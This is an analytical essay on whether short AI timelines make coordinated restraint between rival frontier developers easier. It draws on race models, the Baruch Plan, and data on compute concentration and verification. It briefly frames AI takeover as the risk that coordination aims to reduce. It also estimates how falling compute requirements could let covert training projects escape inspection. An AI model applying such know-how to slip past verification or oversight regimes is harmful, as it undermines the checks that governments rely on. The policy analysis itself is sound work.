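# Do short AI timelines make restraint between rivals easier?

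## What does it mean to say that short timelines help restraint?

Frontier training is the process that produces the most capable AI models. A developer runs huge amounts of text, code and other data through a neural network, adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs improve, and then trains it further on tasks such as programming. This takes many thousands of specialized chips, running for weeks or months in data centers that draw as much electricity as a town. Researchers use the word "compute" for the chips, buildings and power together. A frontier developer is a company or state program that can train a model at or near the best existing level.

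Some frontier developers are rivals, and so are some of the governments behind them. If they come to think that the next models are dangerous, they may want to hold back, but none of them will want to do so alone. Restraint between rivals means a slowdown, cap or pause in frontier development that they observe together, with or without a treaty. A treaty will usually need verification, which means agreed ways for each party to check that the other keeps its commitments, such as inspectors in data centers or meters on chips. Rivals can also hold back without agreed inspection, in a standoff where each fears the other's response. The proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) would base such a standoff on threats of sabotage.

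In this debate, a timeline is how soon someone expects AI that can shift the balance of power. A short timeline means within a few years, and a long one means a decade or several decades. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to surpassing the best human experts. It could last months or many years, even if the timeline is short.

Some people who think about AI have held that if dangerous AI has to come, rivals will find it easier to agree to hold back if it comes soon. One would expect the opposite, because diplomacy is slow and rivals with only three years will probably not reach an agreement that might take ten years.

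### Where the claim comes from

The best-known statement of this view comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It appears in a footnote to *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI's 2023 essay on how it meant to handle artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. Altman distinguished possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought short timelines with slow takeoff were the safest combination, in part because "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination" (quoted from the Alignment Forum copy, *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*).

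He did not explain why. In another footnote he came close to giving a reason, writing that building AGI seems to require huge amounts of compute, so "the world will know who is working on it". In the body of the essay, he wanted the most advanced efforts to agree at some point to limit the growth of training compute, and major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. He also expected that developers would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures".

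Altman also argued for the same box on the basis of what he called compute overhang. If AI researchers stopped work for ten years while factories kept making chips, they would return to a large supply of cheap chips, and their systems could improve very suddenly. If AGI comes early, there are fewer spare chips, so takeoff should be slower. But a developer in the middle of a construction boom can keep adding compute for years, so AGI that arrives early may also have plenty of room to grow.

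Critics objected more to OpenAI's conduct than to its reasoning. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander compared the essay to a statement from an oil company that plans to address climate change well at some unspecified time but keeps pumping oil until then. He suspected that such a company would keep waiting for conclusive proof of a crisis and never get it. A commenter under *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond* was more willing to accept that short timelines might be good for coordination, but only if the people involved are actually trying to coordinate. The commenter thought the release of ChatGPT had shortened timelines and made coordination worse.

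The same commenter recalled hearing the idea years earlier from someone who did not run an AI lab, and said it had changed their mind considerably. In that older form, the idea is an open question about whether an agreement not to build AGI gets easier or harder to reach over time. There are good arguments on each side. Several considerations suggest that it gets harder. Chips get cheaper, so more groups can afford to try. More well-funded teams enter the field, and the leader's margin shrinks. Governments and investors see impressive demonstrations and realize what they could gain. People may also give up a distant benefit more readily than an imminent one, which would favor making promises early.

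But restraint could also become easier with time. Arguments that AI is dangerous have moved from the fringe towards respectability over the years, and may become more widely accepted. Monitoring technology may improve. Better security would let a developer wait without worrying that somebody will steal its work and deploy it first. And as safety research matures, rivals can propose waiting until a particular problem is solved, which is easier to agree to than waiting with no stated end. We don't know how much each of these considerations matters, so weighing them in the abstract does little to settle whether short timelines help.

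### Three claims and a reply

It helps to split the favorable argument into the claims that carry it, since each could be true without the others.

1. If dangerous AI comes soon, few developers will be able to build it.
2. If it comes soon, building it will take so much compute, in such large data centers, that rivals can see who is doing it.
3. If it comes soon, leaders will feel the danger vividly, and feel it at the same time.

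Restraint gets harder as the number of developers grows, because an agreement not to build something needs everyone who could build it. Each new frontier developer is one more party to persuade, and a single refusal can undo the agreement. If timelines are short, the parties who must agree will be close to the current set of developers. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automatic by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of the current front-runners in the United States very likely reaches that point first. By 2045, the United States and China are about equally likely to lead, and today's leading companies may have fallen behind long before then.

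The claim about compute concerns whether rivals can detect each other's AI projects. A data center the size of an industrial estate is hard to hide. But algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in methods, lowers the compute needed for a given capability, and chips are getting cheaper. A model that needs a giant site today might need only a modest one in ten years, which would make a covert project much easier to run.

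The claim about danger supplies the motive for restraint. In late 2026, for example, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concluded that AI could replace the best human AI researchers in 2027. It therefore called it "incredibly urgent" to pause frontier development or slow it substantially, ideally through an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement. That urgency depends on the forecast, because there would have been little reason to ask for a pause this winter if the same AI had been expected in 2045.

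Even if all three claims are true, restraint could still fail, because a short timeline also leaves rivals less time to do what they must before they can rely on one another. They have to negotiate, build and test ways to verify compliance, and see each other keep smaller promises before they risk larger ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a day to greet another tree while an army cuts down his forest. He observes that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Cheating may also bring a larger advantage in a short race, since a six-month lead matters more when the finish is one year away than when it is twenty years away. So the dispute is over whether the things that make restraint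 easier to arrange outweigh the lack of time to arrange it.

### When AI arrives, when rivals act, and how long takeoff lasts

Much of the disagreement comes from confusing the date when dangerous AI arrives, the date when rivals attempt restraint, and the length of the takeoff. "Short timelines" refers only to the date of arrival, but much of the argument that they help restraint is about the date of the attempt.

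Suppose that in 2027 the leading developers and their governments negotiate a cap on training compute. Whether dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in 2029 or 2045, the negotiations involve the same number of parties with the same data centers, which are equally hard for an inspector to find. Anyone who acts in 2027 can therefore use whatever advantage comes from having few developers and concentrated compute, even if dangerous AI is still eighteen years away. The short timeline adds only a reason for the parties to negotiate.

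A defender of the favorable argument can answer that if the danger were due in 2045, nobody would negotiate over it in 2027. If rivals only ever act when the danger looks close, then a later arrival means later talks, and a short timeline does put the talks at a time when there are few developers. This seems right, but the argument then depends on political procrastination, and it is weaker wherever somebody can persuade rivals to start early.

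A cap signed in 2027 against a danger in 2045 must hold for eighteen years before it matters, while chips get cheaper. A shorter timeline reduces that wait, but the agreement may still have to last a long time, because restraint that works postpones the danger. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that timelines become longer if the labs or governments limit the pace of frontier development. Rivals who stop in 2027 and are still holding back in 2040 have to police the chips of 2040, however short their timeline was when they began.

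The motive also depends on what leaders believe about timelines, and forecasts current in late 2026 run from 2027 to 2050, partly because forecasters are predicting different milestones. Lifland and colleagues of the AI Futures Project expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team in the world without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. These forecasts come from a November revision that shortened their timelines sharply. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, had moved Kokotajlo's median for a lesser milestone, an automated coder, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*,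 shortened their timelines only slightly. The main cause of the November revision was a report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which estimated that Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the published report lacks some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk, and he puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AGI in 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, and Inc. Russia reports that his co-founder Shane Legg has raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 percent. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that internal data from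 OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the fast forecasts imply. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, cites a Forecasting Research Institute expert panel with a median of 2050, on a demanding definition that requires AI to beat top-decile experts at 90 percent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost.

Recent progress is some evidence against the longest timelines. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and it is weak evidence about 2050. For restraint, though, whether the leaders on both sides believe the same thing may matter more than who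 is right. If a government that expects dangerous AI in 2027 asks for a pause, a government that expects it in 2050 will see no reason to give up a valuable industry.

Of the three quantities, the length of the takeoff is the easiest to overlook. Raemon, in *'Slow' takeoff is a terrible term for 'maybe even faster takeoff, actually'*, admits to having long taken "slow takeoff" to mean something like a long timeline. But some people expect a short timeline and a slow takeoff. *Not all short timelines are created equal*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes people who don't worry much because they expect AGI very soon but think it will transform the real world only very slowly. The difference matters to rivals because a slow takeoff may leave years in which everyone can see what AI is doing and nobody has yet won, while a fast one may leave a few months.

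Altman favors short timelines with a slow takeoff, but it is doubtful that the two will occur together. Forethought expects slower takeoff to come with longer timelines, for two reasons. First, AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip design or more chip production, and it will probably take over the faster of these loops earlier. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to get, AGI will take longer to arrive and progress after it will be slower too. Recent evidence also suggests that short timelines will come with a fast takeoff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, and as moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it reaches superintelligence. He calls his views tentative, and the evidence comes from one company. Still, anyone who cites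 the 2023 footnote in favor of short timelines should probably now expect the fast takeoff that Altman hoped short timelines would avoid.

### Easier restraint, or more effective effort?

People who work on AI risk often say that short timelines are "higher leverage", which is different from saying that they make restraint easier. Forethought defines leverage as the expected impact of a strategy if a particular timeline turns out to be true. For work against AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, the impact is the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of the future if there is no takeover.

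Two members of the team estimated how that value varies with the timeline. Each multiplied the probabilities that no tiny group ends up controlling nearly everything, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values have power, and that they do not then go wrong in working out or combining what they want. One estimated 0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50, or about 0.21, for 2027 and about 0.27 for 2035. The other estimated 0.044 and 0.068. The 2035 value is about 1.3 times the 2027 value in the first estimate and 1.5 times in the second, so somebody who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would have to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately would manage this, but thinks funders do better to aim at dates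 nearer 2035.

Both estimators admit that their inputs are guesses, and guesses made on a different day might reverse the order. More importantly for this question, the four factors don't include the chance that rivals agree to hold back. Some of what gives short timelines their leverage is bad for restraint. The risk is higher, so there is more of it to remove, and governments have had less time to notice the problem, so one more person's work counts for more. The 2027 scenario includes no binding international agreement on transformative AI.

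Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign for an agreement raises the chance of reaching one from 2 to 6 percent if AI comes in 2027, and from 40 to 42 percent if it comes in 2045. The campaign adds twice as many percentage points in the short timeline, but an agreement is still seven times as likely in the long one.

The two questions overlap in one respect. Forethought expects people concerned with AI safety to have more influence on a short timeline, because many of them now work at or with the leading companies and would find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project or in China. That influence would help them persuade a particular developer to be careful. Getting rivals to hold back together is harder, and how much harder depends first on how many rivals there are.

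## Do fewer frontier developers make an agreement easier?

The economist Mancur Olson made the classic argument that small groups cooperate more easily than large ones in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When nobody can keep others from enjoying a shared benefit, such as clean air or a safer pace of AI development, each party has a reason to free ride, or leave the others to provide it. Olson argued that small groups resist this better because each member gets a larger share of the benefit and knows that its own contribution matters. In a group of three hundred, hardly anyone would notice if one member dropped out.

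Political scientists applied the idea to states, which have no government above them to enforce their promises. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) attributed cooperation between states to what each stands to gain or lose, whether they expect to deal with each other again, and how many of them there are. More parties make an agreement harder to negotiate, cheating more likely, and the cheater harder to identify. They also make it harder to punish only the cheater. If one of two states breaks a deal, the other can retaliate by dropping it, but in a deal among ten states, dropping it also punishes the eight others that kept it.

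A single holdout can undo restraint in AI, so the odds that restraint holds fall quickly as the number of developers grows. Suppose each developer independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping its word (an invented figure). The chance that all of them do is then 73 percent with three developers, 53 percent with six and 35 percent with ten. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes this as a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

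But the number of developers doesn't by itself determine whether they cooperate. A standard result about repeated games is that any number of players can sustain cooperation if they care enough about the future and can see what the others do. Even two players may fail to cooperate if neither can see what the other does, or if each would come out ahead by cheating just once.

### Races with two teams and with five

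*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of how the number of developers affects the danger. Each of n teams has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first, so a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by dropping precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

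A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI succeeds, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to µ, so a larger µ means that skill matters more compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, which is a lot if µ is 1 and very little if µ is 20.

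In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one of the n teams lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth se to it. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the risk of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero once µ reaches en. More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win, and so its own safety cut is less likely to cause a disaster.

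The model also covers teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. At maximum enmity (e = 1), the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, µ = 1 | 5 teams, µ = 1 | 2 teams, µ = 2 | 5 teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
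| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. The result reverses only if each team knows just its own capability and skill matters far more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams. Five teams become safer than two once µ passes about 3.8 at e = 0.5, or about 7.3 at e = 1. By then the risk has already fallen to about 5 percent and 2.5 percent respectively, so extra teams help only in races that are already fairly safe.

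Enmity between teams can matter as much as the number of teams. When nobody knows anyone's capability, the number of teams (n) and their enmity (e) enter the risk formula only as a product, so halving either lowers the risk by the same amount. Four companies that mildly dislike losing to each other (e = 0.5) run the same risk as two states that would find defeat as bad as catastrophe (e = 1). A short timeline may therefore keep the number of rivals down without lowering the risk, if the remaining rivals are more hostile to each other.

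In models of the race, knowing rivals' capabilities can make it more dangerous. If all capabilities are public, the leader drops just enough precautions to stay ahead of the runner-up, so the danger is greatest when the two are close. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* qualifies this result, finding that rivals cut corners when they discover they are close but compete less when they discover they are far apart. These findings complicate an agreement, which needs rivals to know a good deal about each other. But the teams in these models have no agreement to check, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

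Developers in the model also choose their precautions only once, so they can't see a rival stop or respond by stopping too. The model therefore measures the temptation an agreement would have to overcome, not the chance of reaching one.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also suggests that restraint is easier with fewer developers. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If more firms share the same total, they put more of it into speed. Beyond a critical market size, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In an interview with UChicago Harris (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. In the model, if a firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well.

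Other models show that cutting the number of developers to two is not enough to secure restraint. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026) models two firms that advance a technology until they decide to stop, while the risk grows of a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each sees at once when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, neither goes beyond a definite point. The same holds for more than two firms. But if news of a stop travels too slowly, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops. If each firm thinks it likely enough that its rival would never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. In a companion model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), the firms can slow down and speed up again, and mutual slowing is harder to sustain when they can hide new capabilities until release. So two firms that distrust each other may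 do worse than five that can see one another stop.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) adds a little evidence from people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind that paid more immediately but built up a private risk. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's behavior both contributed to unsafe choices, even with just one opponent. The experiment didn't include larger groups, so it doesn't show whether they would have made more unsafe choices.

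### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

Judging by released models, three companies are at the frontier in late 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A looser count of about five includes Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, which are close behind. The count rises to nine if it includes China's DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, whose strong models generally trail the American leaders by some months. All nine companies belong to just two states. These counts are rough because developers may have better models in-house than the ones they release.

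When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the strict count was one. No rival had a model that clearly matched it for most of that year, though Google and Anthropic were closest. The number of developers at the very front then rose from one to three in about three years, and the group behind them grew as well. This weakens the favorable argument, because three years is about the length of a short timeline. A short timeline keeps the number lower than a long one would, but the number can still grow.

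Still, far more than nine groups want to build AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these programs can't afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement made now could leave them out.

The heads of the leading companies can also talk to each other, as we would expect in a small group if Olson is right. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In September, Amodei publicly called for slowing the frontier, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support. Such public statements commit them to little, and all four men lead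 American companies.

### Two governments with several companies each

If each government could bind its own companies, a deal between Washington and Beijing would be enough. It would involve one pair of rivals, rather than the 36 pairs among nine companies.

But each government would first have to win that authority at home. Axelrod and Keohane (1985), in *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy*, call such situations multilevel games, in which the outcome at one level may not be compatible with the outcome at another. Suppose Washington and Beijing negotiate a cap on training. An American company that is about to overtake its competitors will lobby against the cap, because it would keep the company in second place. A company outside the leading group may call the agreement a cartel. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics already warn that government intervention could mainly protect incumbents.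 American companies could instead start with an agreement among themselves, but then each would worry about Chinese developers who had promised nothing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same trade-off at both levels, noting that companies that delay a release for more testing may lose customers to less cautious competitors, and that countries may hesitate to adopt safety measures if they think others won't.

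It is also harder to tell who is responsible for a violation than it would be if each country acted as a single player. If a Chinese company exceeds the cap, Washington can't easily tell whether Beijing ordered it, tolerated it or failed to notice, and Beijing would have the same trouble with an American company.

Even if the governments did act as two players, whether that made an agreement easier would depend on what each stood to gain from racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that people who favor racing see the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If that view is right and the players meet only once, two players will race just as surely as twenty would. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that supporters of racing overestimate its benefits, and that racing makes the opponent more likely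 to race. If their objection is right, each side may prefer to hold back as long as the other does too, and then having only two parties to reassure is an advantage.

### Should the West have one project?

Merging the Western projects would be one way to get closer to two players. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style program to reach AGI. Davidson and Hadshar weigh the general idea in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

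Merging the Western companies' efforts into one project would end most of the racing between them, though teams inside the project might still compete. It would also pool their chips, which could lengthen the American lead over China and leave more time to pause near the end. And a single project might be easier to protect against theft.

China's response could cancel these gains. Beijing might merge its own projects, speed up, or try harder to steal the trained models. Davidson and Hadshar even consider the possibility that it would blockade Taiwan, which makes many of the chips. They also expect that it would be politically harder for a project founded to beat China to slow down at the decisive moment, even with a longer lead. This seems to me the most serious objection when it comes to restraint, because the merged project would be negotiating with the country it was openly created to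 beat.

Their own main worry is concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct, and whoever controlled it might be able to take over the government. Their best guess is that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress how uncertain this is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are somewhat more favorable to consolidation, which reduces risk in some versions of their model. Adding a cautious public project could also help in their model, so the best number of developers isn't always the smallest.

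Losing competitors would also make an agreement with China harder to verify. Rival companies watch each other closely and hire each other's staff, so they are well placed to notice cheating. The Chinese government would have less reason to believe an American promise if the only people outside the project who could check it had joined it.

### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the number of rivals was about as small as it can get. The United States had the only atomic bombs, and the Soviet Union was the main challenger. On June 14, ten months after Hiroshima, Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, presented a plan for international control of atomic energy. He told the delegates that they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

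Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and would license or inspect the rest. Violators would face swift punishment, which no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union responded five days later by proposing to ban atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and keep the veto. In December ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

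Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, would have failed even without some of the obstacles it faced. Several of those obstacles would also apply to AI.

One was the order of the steps. Baruch wanted to start with a survey of Soviet resources. The United States would give up little until later and could walk away once it had the results. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its science and of its uranium, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to play. An AI agreement would probably also start with an inventory, of chips and data centers, and the weaker side would have the same complaint.

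Inspection posed a related problem, because any monitoring thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to his state's survival. The same problem applies to AI and may be worse there because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, AI development is harder for outsiders to detect than nuclear tests and missile deployments.

American officials were also too confident of their lead. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But in 1948 Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, was still comparing Soviet industry to an oxcart. A government that expects to stay ahead for a long time has little reason to negotiate away its lead. The smaller gap between American and Chinese AI developers should make such confidence harder to sustain, although it may persist.

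Other causes were more specific to the period. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. The two governments were also quarreling over Poland, Germany and Iran. Today's leaders may be no more flexible, but we can't infer their views from Stalin's. Domestic politics, however, will affect any negotiation. Truman chose Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and Baruch then spent much of his effort on the veto. Critics considered that issue irrelevant because a serious violation would end the agreement whatever the voting rules.

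An agreement on AI is in some ways harder than one on the bomb, because private companies build AI and already earn money from it, and because there is no obvious point beyond which more AI stops bringing a strategic advantage. But the two sides are closer to parity than in 1946, and Zaidi and Dafoe list parity among the conditions that might have made a deal possible. However, near-equal rivals also have less time to respond to each other.

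The Baruch Plan is a single case, as Zaidi and Dafoe caution, and it shows only that having few rivals is not enough to secure an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union did eventually limit their arsenals in the SALT agreements, which began in 1972 and which ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* cites as proof that bitter rivals can cooperate. By then Britain, France and China had also tested bombs, so the two governments reached agreement when more countries had nuclear weapons than when the Baruch Plan failed.

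They could leave the newcomers out because a cap on two huge arsenals still worked when three other countries had small ones. A pause in frontier AI, by contrast, can exclude smaller developers only while they lack the compute to reach the frontier.

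## Does compute stay concentrated, and for how long?

Most developers lack that compute today. Whether they will still lack it in five or ten years depends on two opposing trends. The leaders keep building larger data centers, while better methods keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires.

Researchers measure a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. They often compare chips with the H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. A data center with the performance of a thousand H100s has a thousand H100-equivalents, whatever chips it contains.

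### Who has the chips

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers about 500 AI supercomputers that came into use between 2019 and early 2025. By March 2025 the United States hosted about 75 percent of their total performance, or 850,000 H100-equivalents, and China hosted about 15 percent, or 110,000. The European Union hosted 50,000. Companies owned about 80 percent of the total, up from less than 40 percent in 2019. The largest government machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, had 22 percent of the performance of the largest company site, xAI's Colossus.

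The dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, so these shares are approximate. China's share seemed to reach 40 percent at the start of 2022, but Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether it did or whether their data missed too many American machines. They are more confident in the recent national shares, which they checked against other data. But a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because many owners rent out their chips over the internet.

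Colossus, one of the largest sites, had 200,000 chips and drew about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 American households. The power needs of the leading sites have doubled every year. If this continues, the largest would need about 850 megawatts by September 2026 and 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors, by 2030.

Even so, no single site holds much of the world's compute. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, projected that the world's stock would grow tenfold from March 2025 to 100 million H100-equivalents in December 2027. That implies a stock of about 10 million in March 2025, of which Colossus had roughly 2 percent. A developer also doesn't need the largest site to train a frontier model. According to Pilz and colleagues, the largest company machines between 2019 and 2025 consistently had about ten times the performance that the largest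 training runs required, not counting the experiments before a run. Compute is therefore much more concentrated by country than by site, which helps two governments that want an agreement more than it helps an inspector who hopes to watch only a handful of sites.

The public record may also miss much of the newest compute. In December 2025, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found that 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters mainly used Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100. Yet the newer Blackwell chips already supplied nearly twice as much installed compute as Hopper chips. Either owners had not publicly documented their largest Blackwell clusters, or they had spread the chips across smaller ones.

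Chip production is more concentrated than chip ownership. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander points out that only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, can design AI chips, and only a few manufacturers, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China, can make them. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. This concentration is a large part of why the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes compute as one of the most promising things to verify. Unlike with ideas, governments can control where chips go or require changes to the chips themselves.

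### The same model three years later

Suppose a frontier training run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. An H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second during training, or roughly 40 percent of its theoretical maximum. A single chip would need 1.25 × 10¹² seconds, or about 40,000 years, to finish the run. To finish in three months, a developer would need about 160,000 chips.

Suppose better methods reduce the compute needed for the same capability by a constant factor each year. The table shows what the run would take after three years. Its last column assumes 1.5 kilowatts per chip, as at Colossus.

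| Yearly fall in compute needed | H100-years | H100s for a three-month run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's run | 40,000 | 160,000 | 240 MW |
| 3 times | 1,500 | 6,000 | 9 MW |
| 6 times | 180 | 730 | 1.1 MW |
| 16 times | 10 | 40 | 0.06 MW |

It matters a great deal which rate is right, because a run that needs one of the largest industrial sites in the world would come to need only an ordinary data center at the slowest rate, and a few racks in a basement at the fastest.

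The threefold rate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of five to fourteen months. That interval corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3, so sixfold is slightly above the range. In a January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls, Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold. If AI doubled the speed at which researchers find improvements, they would make two years' worth of progress in one, and fourfold would become sixteenfold. METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before makes this harder to dismiss, but sixteenfold is still best treated as a bad case, because the estimate covers one company's overall progress and doesn't measure savings in training compute.

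Hardware improves as well. Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips in general have become about 1.4 times as fast each year in the number format most common in training. After three years at that rate, a new chip is about 2.6 times as fast, so about 2,300 of them could do the work of the 6,000 H100s in the table. The performance of leading supercomputers grew 2.5 times a year while their hardware costs grew 1.9 times, so each dollar also bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before.

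Small projects would probably do worse than the table suggests, because some improvements in method save a great deal of compute in a huge run and very little in a small one. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* estimates that about 90 percent of progress depends on scale. A reply in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less than frontier compute have been rare. If this is right, a rate measured on the leaders' models overstates what a project with a few thousand chips would gain.

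But other commenters worry that someone will find a much more efficient way to learn, since the human brain shows that one exists. In a thread under *Additional research for Plan A*, a commenter assumes that a brain needs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Over twenty-five years, that is about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, or 60 H100-years, roughly 600 times less than the run in the example. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of a thousand or more, and nobody knows how to copy the way it learns. Still, the comparison suggests that today's training runs use far more compute than learning requires.

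These trends also cause problems for any rule based on a fixed amount of compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, notes that a regulator with a fixed threshold will have to handle a large number of qualifying models or keep raising the threshold. But to keep covering the same capability, the threshold has to fall. At the threefold annual rate, a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to drop to about 2 × 10²⁵ within three years. The regulator can therefore raise the threshold to follow the frontier or lower it to follow a fixed level of danger. If the fixed level is what matters, the regulator will have to watch more and more developers.

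### A moving frontier and a frozen one

The table holds capability constant, but the leading models keep improving. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five each year. At that rate, the leaders would be using 64 to 125 times as much in three years as they do today, and with better methods. Somebody who could then reproduce the 2026 model with 6,000 chips would still be far behind them.

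This is reassuring if the danger comes only from the most capable system at any given time, because the leaders can always use their advantage to defend against weaker systems. It is less reassuring if any AI above a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to design a pandemic, is dangerous regardless of who else has one.

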